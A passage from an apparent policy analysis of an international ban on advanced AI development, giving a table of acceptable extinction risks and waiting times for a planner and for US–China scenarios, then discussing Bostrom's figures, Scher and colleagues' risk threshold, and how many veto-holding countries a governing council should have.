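| United States and China, keeping 60% of the gain | 2.8% | 12 years |
| Planner | 1% | 22 years |
| United States and China, keeping 10% of the gain | 0.5% | 29 years |

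The risk the planner would accept depends on the values assumed in the example. On Bostrom's figures, a planner who counted only people now alive would accept a risk of about 19%, and so would not want the ban. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and would not end the ban until safety researchers had built up a record of success over several years.

More seats on the council would bring its interests closer to the world's. Adding India alone would nearly double the share of humanity its members represent. But Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can respond quickly. Each additional country with a veto could also block a change that the others thought urgent.
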